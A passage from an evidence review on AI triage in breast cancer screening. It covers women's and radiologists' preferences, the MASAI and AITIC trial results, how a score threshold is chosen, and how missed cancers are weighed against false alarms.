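| AI concerned | 18% | −12.997 | 74 | 30 |

The first group cared most about accuracy and little about the role of AI. The group's weights for AI triage and for AI alone are not statistically distinguishable from zero. These respondents were more likely to have attended screening before. They resemble the women in Popic and colleagues' discussions who used the evidence to choose a workflow.

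The AI-averse group could tolerate losing one specialist, but they disliked triage more than three times as much. About one in five of them would choose triage over two specialists if the options were otherwise equal. This group was the most afraid of AI, the least likely to have been screened before, and the most likely to say they would skip screening if AI were introduced.

The third group was older and almost always rejected triage, more firmly than it rejected AI alone. It felt even more strongly about ownership by an international company. Its results should be treated with caution because they have very wide margins of error and include a negative weight for accuracy, which taken literally means that these people preferred less accurate software. More plausibly, ownership and the role of AI decided so many of their choices that the model could not measure much else.

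If a programme adopted rule-out, about 40% of women would therefore be largely indifferent and most of the others would firmly resist it. Shorter waits would win over few of the opponents, since both groups would want time savings several times longer than the present wait.

### Where the 22% comes from

Pearce and colleagues warn in their abstract that introducing AI against community preferences could reduce participation by up to 22%. They did not model triage, so this figure is not an estimate of its effect on participation.

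The 22% comes from comparing two levels of AI accuracy, with AI replacing one radiologist in both cases. The less accurate software outperforms 62% of radiologists, which the researchers took to be the current level, and the more accurate software outperforms all of them. Predicted participation was 21.9% lower with the less accurate software. The 62% figure comes from a 2019 study, so it was already out of date when the survey appeared. It is also below 75%, the lowest level respondents saw.

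Changing the readers had a much smaller effect. Replacing one specialist with AI, rather than having both use AI, reduced predicted participation by 5.3%. Using a local algorithm representing all women raised it by 18.1% compared with an international one representing most women. The weight for triage is about twice that for replacing one reader, so triage would probably reduce predicted participation by more than 5.3%, but the paper gives no figure.

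These predictions covered the 531 respondents who had attended screening before. The researchers also asked the whole sample directly, after each of the eight choices, whether they would take part if the service they had just chosen were introduced. On average, people said no 1.9 times. In all, 57% said they would always attend and 12% said they never would. Some of that 12% may not have been refusing AI, because a third of the sample had never been screened or were unsure whether they had.

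### Women who prefer one radiologist to two

A second Australian experiment was more favourable to AI. Woode, De Silva Perera and colleagues (2025), in *Preferences for the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Screening*, recruited 2,063 women aged 40 to 74 and offered three ways of reading a mammogram: two radiologists, a radiologist with AI, or AI alone. The women liked the radiologist with AI best. They also cared strongly about missed cancers, and preferred fewer false positives and a shorter wait.

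This is consistent with Pearce and colleagues' finding that respondents preferred two specialists to one. Their two specialists also had AI, so removing one gave women nothing in return. In the larger experiment, the two radiologists worked without AI. Many women may want both a person and AI to look at their mammograms, and would give up a second person before giving up either.

Woode and colleagues' design also separates safety from human involvement more cleanly. Respondents were told each service's rates of missed cancers and false alarms, so they did not have to guess which was safer. With those rates held equal, women still preferred a radiologist with AI to AI alone, so their preference does not come only from a belief that people make fewer mistakes. The experiment did not include triage of either kind, so it can't show whether they would want a human to read every low-risk mammogram.

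The researchers also tested the effect of information. All the women read a standard description of AI in screening, and a randomly chosen group read more about its possible benefits. That group had a significantly stronger preference for mixed reading over two radiologists. In a later summary, *AI and breast screening*, Woode, De Silva Perera and colleagues (2026) report that the group was also less likely to avoid screening. These results show that reading more about the benefits of AI makes women more favourable to it. An equally full account of the risks might have had less effect, or the opposite effect.

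Women also wanted clear accountability for errors, and did not want the software's developers to be solely accountable. Women expressed similar views in other surveys. In Dallas, 57.7% would hold everyone involved accountable if AI missed a cancer, and only 14.9% would hold the manufacturer responsible. In Ireland, 73.7% would blame both the radiologist and the developer for a mistake in a joint reading. Responsibility is harder to share when AI rules out a mammogram, because no radiologist has read it. A programme would have to make someone else accountable, such as the clinician who approved the threshold.

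Early results from a British choice experiment, which Charlotte Branson presented at a conference, fit this pattern. According to the University of Aberdeen's *User Preferences for the Use of AI*, women preferred AI to take part in decisions without replacing people, and most valued higher cancer detection and shorter waits. False positives and overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm) had little influence on their choices. The university has given no weights for these preferences, so nobody can yet calculate a British equivalent of the 21 days.

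### What women do when AI arrives

People answering a questionnaire do not have to live with the service they choose. When clinics have used AI, very few women have refused it. De Vries and colleagues report that 93 of the 17,421 women (0.5%) attending screening during the GEMINI study in Aberdeen in 2023 opted out. Pearce and colleagues also note that few women have dropped out of trials of AI in screening, citing MASAI.

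These rates are weak evidence of how women would view rule-out, because women who stayed in either study kept the human reading that surveys suggest they value most. GEMINI also included women unless they opted out, so refusing took some effort. In the Norwegian survey, only a little over half of respondents said they would join a study of AI triage. Much of the gap between that figure and 99.5% may exist because agreeing to something new is different from not objecting to it.

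Some American women have even paid for AI. Applied Radiology's *Women Will Pay for AI-Enhanced Breast Cancer Screening* describes a programme at 10 practices that screened 747,604 women in a year. Women who chose to enrol had their mammograms read by a radiologist and by AI, and an expert breast radiologist reviewed any disagreement. The cancer detection rate was 43% higher among enrolled women, although the researchers attributed about half of that increase to higher-risk women enrolling more often. The study's senior author works for the AI company DeepHealth. The enrolment is good evidence that women want AI in addition to a radiologist, but it does not show that they would accept AI instead of one.

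A programme could settle the matter by offering rule-out, letting women ask for human readers instead, and recording how many do. Their choices would greatly affect how much work rule-out saves. If women refused at the GEMINI rate, rule-out in the earlier example would need 10,050 readings per 10,000 women instead of 10,000. If everyone in Pearce and colleagues' AI-averse and AI-concerned groups asked for two human readers, it would need 16,000, and most of the saving over double reading would be lost.

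## What conditions do radiologists and other clinicians set?

Most radiologists surveyed would let AI take over one of two readings but would not let it work alone. They disagree about rule-out triage. Their demands are more technical than those of the women being screened. They want national guidelines, tests on local mammograms, monitoring, and a way to train new readers once software does much of the routine work.

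### British readers before the trials

In May 2020, De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues asked accredited British mammogram readers about four uses of AI (*AI in breast screening mammography*, 2022). Of the 87 who responded, 77% were consultant radiologists. Respondents most liked having AI replace one of the first two readers, with another specialist settling disagreements. They objected to AI working alone and were divided over rule-out triage and AI as an aid.

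The women surveyed in Aberdeen five months later read almost the same description of triage. About three-quarters approved of it, and even more approved of AI as an aid. These women were less wary of rule-out than the readers, who would no longer read the mammograms it ruled out. The readers' lack of enthusiasm for AI as an aid is easier to understand, because both of them would still have to read every mammogram and also consider the software's opinion, while a woman gets extra scrutiny with no extra burden.

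Readers in the survey also rated the evidence that would persuade them to introduce AI. National guidelines were essential for 77%, studies using nationally representative data for 65%, and independent prospective studies, which follow women as they are screened, for 60%. Local data were essential for 43% and desirable for another 42%. Readers gave little weight to evidence from vendors.

A post on the European Society of Radiology's blog, *AI for reading screening mammograms*, explains why studies of past mammograms are not enough. If software flags an old mammogram that the radiologists cleared, nobody knows what a biopsy would have found, because none was done at the time. In a prospective study, radiologists can recall the woman and find out.

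Another worry is that software may perform worse for local women or on local equipment than it did where it was developed. Not every service can test software itself, so de Vries and colleagues suggest that a large, varied and nationally representative dataset could stand in for local tests.

Local tests may also include too few cancers to reveal a small drop in sensitivity. British readers must read at least 5,000 screening mammograms a year. At the rates in the earlier worked example, 5,000 mammograms include about 34 cancers. Software with 88% sensitivity would catch 30 of them and software with 80% would catch 27, a difference that chance could easily produce. A service that tests software on a year of one reader's work would notice a large rise in false alarms, but probably not a modest rise in missed cancers.

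Nineteen readers added comments. One feared that colleagues would have "too much faith" in AI, and another that it would increase recalls and leave radiologists to deal with the consequences in assessment clinics. A third wanted national guidelines partly for legal protection. One proposed that, before results went out, AI should check every mammogram that readers had called normal, as a safety net.

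Only about a tenth of Britain's 800 or so mammogram readers took part, and they answered before any large trial had reported. Several said their support depended on evidence they had not yet seen.

### Referring doctors and radiologists in the United States

Hendrix and colleagues ran two choice experiments with American clinicians, using a method similar to that of the Australian experiment with women. The first, in 2021, involved primary care doctors, who refer women for screening but do not read the images. Rule-out triage was acceptable to 76% of them, while 24% wanted a radiologist to confirm every image. Those who accepted triage would let AI decide on mammograms that were likely to be negative, according to a brief account in *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence support system for breast cancer screening*.

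The other experiment, *Radiologist preferences for artificial intelligence-based decision support during screening mammography interpretation* (2022), involved 66 radiologists in eight states. Each chose eight times among two hypothetical AI tools and screening without AI. They were most interested in a tool that caught 94% of cancers, marked fewer than 25% of mammograms, and showed its marks only after they had finished their own review. For tools that predict a woman's future risk, they preferred models that use clinical information as well as images.

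Among the 10,000 women in the earlier example, software that marked a quarter of mammograms would mark 2,500, including those of 64 of the 68 women with cancer. That is about 39 marked mammograms for every cancer marked. Radiologists might tolerate this if a mark only prompted them to look again, but if every mark led to a recall, the programme would recall five times as many women as the Australian one does.

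Between 46% and 60% of the radiologists intended to adopt any of the tools offered. Another 26% to 33% were enthusiastic about AI but lost interest if the features did not suit them. For this group, details such as when the marks appear could determine whether they use AI.

Every tool in this experiment assisted a radiologist, so the results cannot show whether American radiologists would accept the rule-out triage that most primary care doctors accepted. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* describes how one American academic centre introduced AI in March 2024, also to assist radiologists. The AI's output is advisory, and the radiologist who reads the mammogram decides whether to recall the woman.

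### Radiologists and women in Serbia

Jovanović and colleagues held discussion groups with both radiologists and women, which makes it easier to compare what they want. In July 2024 they met with nine radiology specialists in one group and seven trainees in another, and the two women's groups followed in August. The discussion guides differed, but both covered what AI might do in screening and the obstacles to using it.

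Serbia's programme requires double reading with arbitration, but one radiologist from a small town said her hospital managed only a single reading, usually at night and often on a Sunday. AI has an obvious use in a shortage like this, and the radiologists were cautiously in favour of it. They imagined it replacing one reader under supervision, flagging what a tired reader might overlook, or acting as a fourth reader for reassurance. On triage, one trainee argued that it is far easier to train a model to reject normal mammograms than to identify an abnormality.

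Before trusting AI, the clinicians wanted it to be scientifically validated and assessed by an independent body, and they wanted to test it themselves on thousands of mammograms. They worried that the independent body might be corrupt and approve software that did not perform as specified. Even if AI met all these conditions, they would not trust it completely and would always put their own opinion first.

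One specialist would not sign off on AI results, but would run the software on a case that looked benign to see whether its result matched their reading. If the radiologist's opinion prevails whatever the software shows, this check can only reassure the radiologist. It can help correct a mistake only if a mismatch makes the radiologist look again or ask a colleague.

Most of the women wanted only doctors to read mammograms, with no AI assistance. They expected software to break down like any other machine, and thought doctors had experience and empathy that it lacked. Ideally, they would choose the radiologist themselves. One woman who favoured combining doctors and AI wanted to know who had corrected the AI and what that radiologist's background was.

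| | Radiologists | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Role for AI | Replacing or supporting a reader, under supervision | None for most, supervised assistance for a few |
| Final say | The radiologist | The radiologist |
| What would earn trust | Validation, independent assessment and personal testing | Visible improvements in care |
| Main doubts | Complex cases, errors and a corrupt assessor | Reliability, breakdowns and loss of human contact |
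| Hoped-for benefit | Faster work and fewer mistakes from fatigue | Shorter waits |

Both the radiologists and the women wanted a radiologist to have the final say, but they disagreed about whether software should take part at all. The radiologists wanted to see a product pass tests before trusting it, while the women relied on doctors they knew or thought competent. A favourable national assessment might therefore satisfy many radiologists but make little difference to the women.

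They described much the same failings in the service, including long waits and poor organisation. Some women thought Serbia should first repair its equipment and make appointments easier to get.

Responsibility for removing mammograms from the reading list hardly came up, although a couple of radiologists said somebody would have to answer for software errors. However, in an Australian survey that Jovanović and colleagues cite, most radiologists said they would be uncomfortable taking responsibility for AI triage.

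On most topics, no more than two people in each group of radiologists, fewer than a third of the group, gave most of the answers. Most of the trainees were in their second or third year, and Serbian trainees do not cover breast radiology until their fourth.

### Does using AI change readers' conditions?

Before AI became routine, Högberg, Larsson and Lång surveyed 47 Swedish radiologists for *Anticipating artificial intelligence in mammography screening* (2023), and 38 were positive or somewhat positive about AI. When asked to choose one use, 21 wanted AI to replace one of two readers and 14 wanted it added to double reading. Only six chose triage, and two chose AI alone. About a third saw considerable risks, and another third were unsure about them.

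Seven radiologists who had worked with AI also preferred it as a complement to human readers rather than an independent reader. Engström and Viberg Johansson (2024), in *‘Humans think outside the pixels’*, interviewed them at Capio S:t Göran Hospital in Stockholm during the ScreenTrustCAD clinical trial. The radiologists were comfortable with the software's ambiguous and sometimes wrong results, and did not feel it undermined their profession. They had used it for about a year by then, according to Klingvall and Fernow (2024), in *New study on radiologists' experiences of using AI to detect breast cancer*. They valued it mainly for confirming their decisions, and less for finding things they had missed.

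The hospital nevertheless became the first to replace its second reader with AI in population-wide screening. For *Risk inventory and mitigation actions for AI in medical imaging*, Gerigoorian, Kloub and colleagues (2025) asked ten of the hospital's staff, including three breast radiologists and three radiographers, what could go wrong. With help from two outside experts, they identified 23 risks and 51 ways to reduce them.

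Some of these risks are hard to foresee without knowing how the department works. A woman may mention a symptom to the radiographer, who writes it down. When software replaces one of the two radiologists, only one person is left who might notice the note. The staff's solution was for radiographers to flag such cases in the image archive so that they go to a special list.

The remaining radiologist may also feel more pressure, knowing that nobody else will catch the software's mistakes at that stage. The staff proposed regular meetings and sharing results from the hospital and published studies. These steps would help if the worry is exaggerated, but a radiologist under real pressure might also need more time per mammogram, which would reduce the saving.

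The staff proposed monitoring AI scores over time, both overall and separately for mammograms that the radiologist flagged, those recalled after discussion, and those followed by a cancer diagnosis. Software updates and new X-ray equipment can alter the AI's performance, and the hospital could detect a problem from a sudden shift in the scores before missed cancers come to light. The staff also wanted scientific tests on unusual cases, such as women with breast implants.

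Staff observed that resistance to AI faded as colleagues used it and saw its benefits. This is the most direct evidence that experience changes attitudes, but it is only an impression, since nobody asked the same readers the same questions before and after they used AI. The researchers also chose participants who were involved in introducing AI, and the department's head physician was a co-author. Experience seems at least to have made clinicians' conditions more detailed without removing them.

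A survey in Singapore had similar results. In *Radiologists’ Perspectives on AI Integration in Mammographic Breast Cancer Screening*, Goh, Ng and colleagues (2025) adapted the British questionnaire for 17 radiologists, 13 of them still in training. Each had read at least 500 mammograms with AI, but in a reader study, not in live screening. Eleven supported AI as a companion, seven supported it for triage, and 13 said it should not replace radiologists entirely.

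Respondents in Singapore rated their confidence in AI at 9.3 out of 10 if it had been tested on local data, 8.8 if its use followed national guidelines, and 5.8 if the evidence came from the vendor's own analysis. British readers had put national guidelines ahead of local data, but the difference between the two groups may be small, because Singapore is a city-state and its local data are close to nationally representative.

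One of ten Singaporean radiologists interviewed described ideal triage as software that puts suspicious mammograms first in the queue. That would only reorder the reading list, so clinicians' support for "triage" can be as hard to interpret as women's.

### Whether AI saves work

Seven of the 17 interviewees in Singapore agreed that AI reduces workload. The others thought it added work, because they spent longer on cases where they disagreed with the software. One interviewee felt obliged to investigate mammograms that had looked normal until the software flagged them.

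The Stockholm hospital's head physician, Karin Dembrower, reports the opposite. In a talk described by Mark Nicholls on the website Healthcare in Europe, she said AI had eased the workload of radiologists who used to work evenings and weekends. Dembrower helped to introduce the software and has an interest in its success. But both accounts can be true, because in Singapore the software added a result to look at alongside a radiologist's reading, while in Stockholm it replaced a reading. AI is therefore unlikely to relieve a shortage of radiologists in programmes that keep every human reading.

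Readers in both Britain and Sweden said that using AI to reduce the number of readings would create a problem for training, because junior radiologists learn by reading large numbers of mammograms. The Stockholm staff suggested that juniors make "shadow assessments", reading mammograms for practice without deciding the result. This would protect their skills but use up some of the time saved.

Experienced British readers could also fall below the required minimum of 5,000 mammograms a year. If routing cut everyone's reading by 44%, as it did in MASAI, someone who now reads 8,000 a year would read about 4,500. A service would then need fewer readers, a lower minimum, or extra practice readings. A larger share of the remaining mammograms would also be difficult.

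### What professional bodies ask for

The Royal College of Radiologists, the British professional body, supports testing AI in screening but does not want it to delay hiring radiologists. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the college welcomed the start of recruitment for the next stage of EDITH, a British trial of AI in breast screening, but warned that the trial would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

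Katharine Halliday, president of the Royal College of Radiologists (RCR) when funding for the EDITH trial was announced, set two conditions in *RCR response to the DHSC’s announcement of funding for EDITH*. Expert clinical oversight would be essential, and patients would have to trust and accept AI. Her successor, Stephen Harden, similarly praised AI that assists highly trained doctors when he commented on a lung cancer pilot in *RCR responds to AI and robotic pilot to detect lung cancer* (2026).

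Halliday did not say whether "oversight" applies to each mammogram or to the system as a whole, and the "human control" that women asked for is equally ambiguous. The European Society of Breast Imaging recommends that a radiologist always be allowed to overrule AI. This is harder to reconcile with rule-out, since no radiologist sees the mammograms that the software clears.

The EDITH trial should supply some of the evidence that British readers asked for in 2020. It compares ordinary double reading with AI as second reader and with AI triage. According to ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*, the trial will also measure how accuracy varies between vendors, X-ray systems and groups of women, and develop a plan for monitoring AI after its introduction. During a short start-up period, two experts will still read each mammogram but may also consider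 the AI result, partly to become familiar with it, according to the trial's information sheet for women (University of Warwick, 2026).

### Are radiologists protecting their jobs?

Radiologists have an interest in keeping human readers. Primary care doctors, who have no reading work to lose, mostly accepted rule-out, but British readers were divided and few Swedish radiologists preferred triage. The Royal College insists on hiring more radiologists, which also serves its members.

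But a wish to protect jobs would not explain why British and Swedish readers preferred replacing one human reader with AI to using AI as an aid (by 21 to 14 in Sweden). That choice gives up half of the initial readings, which they can accept because radiologists are in short supply. pharmaphorum's *NHS trial puts AI for breast cancer screening under scrutiny* reports that the health service has about 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and that the Royal College has urged Britain to adopt AI for this reason. In Sweden, radiologists who struggled to find time for screening were more favourable to AI. Self-interest can therefore make radiologists want AI as well as resist it, and this may change if the shortage ends.

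Expertise explains other demands better. Singaporean radiologists complained that software mistook the effects of surgery or radiotherapy for cancer and could not compare a mammogram with earlier ones. In a separate study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 12 of 21 surveyed readers found the software unreliable because it flagged too many calcifications (small calcium deposits), and 12 found it unreliable when earlier images were available. These complaints are specific enough for a vendor or health service to test, whatever the motives of the people who make them.

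Readers are less reliable judges of how well software performs overall. In the same study, 15 of the 21 only "somewhat trusted" the AI, yet replacing the second reader with it was non-inferior in sensitivity and specificity after arbitration. Readers see false alarms at once, but may not learn for a year or more that the software missed a cancer or caught one a colleague would have missed. They therefore learn more from daily use about the software's nuisances than about its effect on women's health.

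The Serbian radiologists would keep the final say even if AI passed every test they had asked for. They may be guarding their status, or they may expect to be blamed for the software's mistakes, but neither explanation fully accounts for their position. Accuracy figures also failed to persuade women who insisted on a human reading, even though their jobs were not at stake.

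## Which mammograms should two radiologists read, and which one or none?

AI scores are useful for deciding how many radiologists should read each mammogram because cancers are concentrated among the highest scores. In a Norwegian study, *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, the 3% of mammograms with the highest scores included more than 80% of the cancers that screening had found. Few people would object to having two radiologists read those mammograms, but it is less clear whether the rest need one reader or none. Two trials with results in 2026 tested different answers. In Sweden's MASAI trial, one radiologist read most of the lower-scoring mammograms. In Spain's AITIC trial, the AI strategy left most of them unread, although radiologists also read every mammogram in parallel as a check.

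### One reader for most women: MASAI

The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to routing triage or ordinary double reading. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the triage in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Software called Transpara scored mammograms from 1 to 10. Those scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those scored 10 went to two. Radiologists could see the score from the start. Only for scores of 8 to 10 could they also switch on marks around suspicious areas, after a first look without them. The software failed to score 368 mammograms (0.7%), which went to ordinary double reading.

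A person therefore decided the result of every mammogram, including the normal ones. According to Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, only radiologists with more than two years' experience could work through the single-reading list. The researchers also planned a safety check after 80,000 women, and could have stopped the trial if screening with AI routing had found only 3 cancers per 1,000 women, but it found 6.1.

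Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines these results with the earlier counts.

| | Routing with AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Human readings, including consensus meetings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
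| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With routing, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no additional false alarms. Consensus meetings were about equally common in both groups, so the single readers did not simply refer doubtful cases to colleagues.

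### What non-inferiority shows

The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, because a method that saves work by overlooking cancers should produce more of them. Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept routing if they could exclude an increase of more than 20%. The ratio between the two groups was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit is below 1.20, so routing was non-inferior, but it would not have been with a margin of 15%.

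Double reading left about 18 interval cancers per 10,000 women, and the confidence interval implies between 11 and 21 with routing. A large increase in missed cancers is therefore unlikely, but the trial does not establish that routing prevents interval cancers. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least as big as the observed 12% reduction about 41% of the time. ecancer's news report on the trial, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), nevertheless presents the reduction as an established effect. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* more accurately calls it nonsignificant.

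The margin is also a value judgement. Lång and colleagues chose it by weighing interval cancers against reading work. In a programme of a million women, a 20% increase would mean about 350 more interval cancers. Researchers set the margin, but women might have views on whether that risk is acceptable in exchange for nearly halving the readings.

The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it probably overstates the benefit. If interval cancers count as misses, screening caught 338 of 420 cancers with routing and 262 of 355 with double reading. Randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of cancers to begin with, yet routing found 76 more at screening, and only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared in that group over the next two years.

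Some of the other 65 were probably cancers that double reading would have caught in a later round. Others may never have caused harm, and chance may explain part of the difference. Leaving out all 65 lowers the sensitivity of routing to about 77% and shrinks its advantage over double reading from seven percentage points to three.

The types of cancer found suggest that much of the gain was useful early detection. Routing found 58 more invasive tumours of up to 20 mm, but no additional lowest-grade in situ cancers (cancers still confined to the milk ducts), which are the most likely to be harmless. It also found nine more in situ cancers of intermediate grade. A second screening round would help test whether the early detection was useful, because cancers caught early in the first round should not appear in the next. MASAI covered only one round, according to AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography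 Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026).

### What one reader finds among the low scores

MASAI's results also suggest what would happen if nobody read the low-scoring mammograms. Lång and colleagues reported results by score for the first 39,996 women in the routing group. The last column assumes, as they do, that a radiologist reads 50 mammograms an hour.

| Score | Mammograms | Human readers | Cancers found | Mammograms per cancer | Reading time per cancer |
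|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | 5,077 | About 100 hours |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 | About 4 hours |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 | About half an hour |

In three-quarters of the mammograms, radiologists found six of the 244 cancers and recalled 253 women who did not have cancer, 41% of all the false positives in the group. These readings achieved the least by the usual measures of screening, although they matter most to women who want a person to judge every image.

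A person might be able to find more than six cancers there. The radiologists knew the scores were low, which may have made them less suspicious, and a second reader might have noticed something the first missed.

Some recalls also had nothing to do with the images. Of the 440 women recalled with scores from 1 to 9, 114 had reported a symptom, such as a lump. Software that analyses only the mammogram cannot take symptoms into account, so a rule-out programme would need to have a person review these women's cases whatever their score.

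### No reader for most women: AITIC

A team led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot tested rule-out triage in the screening programme in Córdoba, using the same version of Transpara as MASAI. Their paired trial, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), included 31,301 women screened between March 2022 and January 2024. Each woman's images went through both strategies, so differences between groups of women can't explain the result.

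OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that, under the AI strategy, software classified mammograms with scores of 1 to 7 as normal, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. Two radiologists also read every mammogram separately without AI, so no woman's normal result depended on software alone during the trial. Had Córdoba adopted the AI strategy alone, radiologists would have read only 36% of mammograms.

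| | AI strategy | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms that no radiologist read | 19,917 | 0 |
| Human readings | 22,768 | 62,602 |
| Cancers found | 228 | 198 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| Recall rate | 5.5% | 4.8% |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 13.2% | 13.2% |

In AITIC, the AI strategy needed 63.6% fewer readings and found 15.2% more cancers, but it raised recalls by 14.8% (confidence interval 9.0% to 20.6%). The researchers had set a margin of 5% for recalls. The whole interval was above that margin, so the trial showed that recalls rose by more than the researchers had been prepared to accept, rather than just failing to rule out such a rise. In MASAI, by contrast, the whole confidence interval for interval cancers was below the margin.

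For every 10,000 women, the AI strategy recalled about 70 more and found about 10 more cancers. The additional recalls were as likely to reveal a cancer as those from double reading. A programme whose assessment clinics are full might still not cope with them, and the radiologists freed from reading would have to do some of the extra assessments.

### Where AITIC's extra cancers came from

Clearing mammograms with software can only reduce the number of recalls and detected cancers, so both increases must have come from the 11,384 mammograms that radiologists still read.

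The two strategies together found 252 cancers, 54 of them only under the AI strategy and 24 only under double reading. The software had cleared 11 of those 24, and radiologists working with AI had read the other 13 without recalling the women. AI-supported reading therefore found a net 41 more cancers, but clearing the low-scoring mammograms missed 11. If Córdoba had kept two AI-supported readers for everyone, it might have found up to 11 more cancers than the AI strategy did, but it would have needed nearly 40,000 more readings.

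Nine of the 11 cleared cancers were in tomosynthesis examinations, which combine X-ray images from several angles into thin slices. That is about one cancer for every 1,000 cleared tomosynthesis examinations, compared with one for every 5,400 cleared ordinary mammograms. The rate for ordinary mammograms is close to MASAI's one per 5,077. These numbers are small, but there was also little benefit for women who had tomosynthesis, since detection and recalls barely changed. A programme using tomosynthesis should not assume that the overall result applies to it.

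A 2026 Norwegian study is more encouraging about tomosynthesis. Yao and Chae report that Moshina and colleagues ran software on 30,724 past examinations and simulated sending only the high-risk ones to a radiologist. This would have removed about 70% of the reading and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. In AITIC, the software cleared 5.6% of the cancers that double reading found, across both kinds of image. Moshina and colleagues also gave the software women's earlier images, which radiologists often complain are missing, but its accuracy did not change significantly.

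AITIC could not measure how many interval cancers would have occurred under the AI strategy. If double reading caught a cancer that the software had cleared, the woman went for tests, so nobody can know when the cancer would otherwise have appeared. Only a trial that leaves low-scoring mammograms unread could show this. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the researchers want more work on the legal and safety questions first.

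### Choosing a threshold

Each trial tested one threshold, but a programme has to choose its own. An earlier simulation shows the trade-off. In *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, Bergan, Larsen and colleagues (2024) used AI software to score 99,489 Norwegian examinations that two radiologists had already read. Screening had found 688 cancers among them. The table shows how many of those cancers the software would have cleared at each threshold, and the last column compares each row with the one above it.

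| Scores cleared | Examinations removed | Detected cancers cleared | Additional examinations removed per additional cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,378 (20%) | 3 (0.4%) | 6,793 |
| 1 to 5 | 55,150 (55%) | 15 (2.2%) | 2,898 |
| 1 to 7 | 70,447 (71%) | 21 (3.1%) | 2,550 |
| 1 to 8 | 78,957 (79%) | 42 (6.1%) | 405 |
| 1 to 9 | 89,083 (90%) | 71 (10.3%) | 349 |

Raising the threshold from 5 to 7 removes 15,297 more examinations and clears six more cancers, or one for every 2,550 examinations. Including score 8 removes another 8,510 but clears 21 more cancers, or one for every 405. This last step accounts for half of the cancers cleared across scores 1 to 8, so the overall average of one per 1,880 examinations makes it look more tolerable than it is. A programme should therefore judge each step separately.

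A cleared cancer may still be found later, when it causes a symptom or at the next screening round two years later. The simulation also ignores what radiologists might gain from AI support. Of the 195 interval cancers in the Norwegian data, 87 had a score of 10 on the earlier mammogram. In a separate review that Bergan and colleagues cite, nearly half of such cases had at least a minimal visible sign in a place the software had marked. At that rate, about 40 of the 87 had a sign that a radiologist could have found, almost twice as many as the 21 cancers cleared at a threshold of 7. These potential gains are an argument for AI support but not for rule-out, because a programme could pursue them without clearing any mammograms.

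The same threshold can also give different results in different places. With the same version of Transpara, scores of 1 to 7 covered 76% of mammograms in MASAI's first analysis, 71% in Bergan and colleagues' data and 64% in Córdoba. In the Norwegian study, 95% of the cancers found in Stavanger had a score of 10, but only 86% of those found in Bergen. A service that copied another's threshold would not know in advance how much work the threshold would save or how many cancers it would clear.

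Updates to the AI also change the results. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, compared the version used in both trials with one available since December 2024, using 117,709 past examinations. Of the 737 cancers found at screening, the old version cleared 32 with scores of 1 to 7, and the new version cleared 10. The two versions cleared about the same number of examinations overall.

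This is a large improvement, but it did not extend to interval cancers. The new version would have cleared 67 of 200, compared with 61 for the old one. Eleven cancers also no longer received the top score, including three that both radiologists had considered at least moderately suspicious. Because of the overall improvement, rule-out may be less risky with current software than it was in the trials. Programmes may also no longer be using the product the trials tested, which is a good reason to rerun old mammograms through each update before relying on it.

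### Weighing missed cancers against false alarms

In simulations like Bergan and colleagues', the software only removes mammograms from a set that radiologists have already read, so it can cancel their recalls but never add any. Because this means sensitivity can't rise and specificity can't fall, the two measures alone can't settle whether rule-out is an improvement. That also depends on how many false alarms one considers as bad as one missed cancer.

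Fan, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices*, propose a way to do this. Four of the five authors worked at the FDA, which would have to judge such products in the United States. Their method starts from relative utility, the benefit of finding a cancer instead of missing it divided by the benefit of giving a healthy woman a normal result instead of recalling her. Relative utility then goes into a simple score:

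score = detection rate − recall rate / (1 + relative utility).

For American screening, Fan and colleagues used a relative utility of 162, an earlier estimate by Abbey and colleagues. For European double reading, Fan and colleagues made their own estimate of 111. With the European figure, each recall counts as a loss of 1/112 of a cancer, so finding one more cancer is worth up to 111 false alarms. They applied this weighting to an earlier Norwegian simulation. The table shows their results converted to 10,000 women.

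| Mammograms ruled out | Women recalled | Cancers found | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 320 | 61 | 58.3 |
| 30% | 260 | 60 | 57.4 |
| 50% | 210 | 58 | 56.6 |
| 70% | 120 | 53 | 52.1 |

Ruling out 70% of mammograms spares 200 women a recall but misses eight cancers. In the score, 200 avoided recalls are worth slightly less than two cancers, so the score falls by about six, or roughly 10%. It falls much less when 30% or 50% are ruled out. Fan and colleagues suggest that the reduced workload might make up for a small loss, but their score doesn't include reading time, so a programme has to make that comparison itself.

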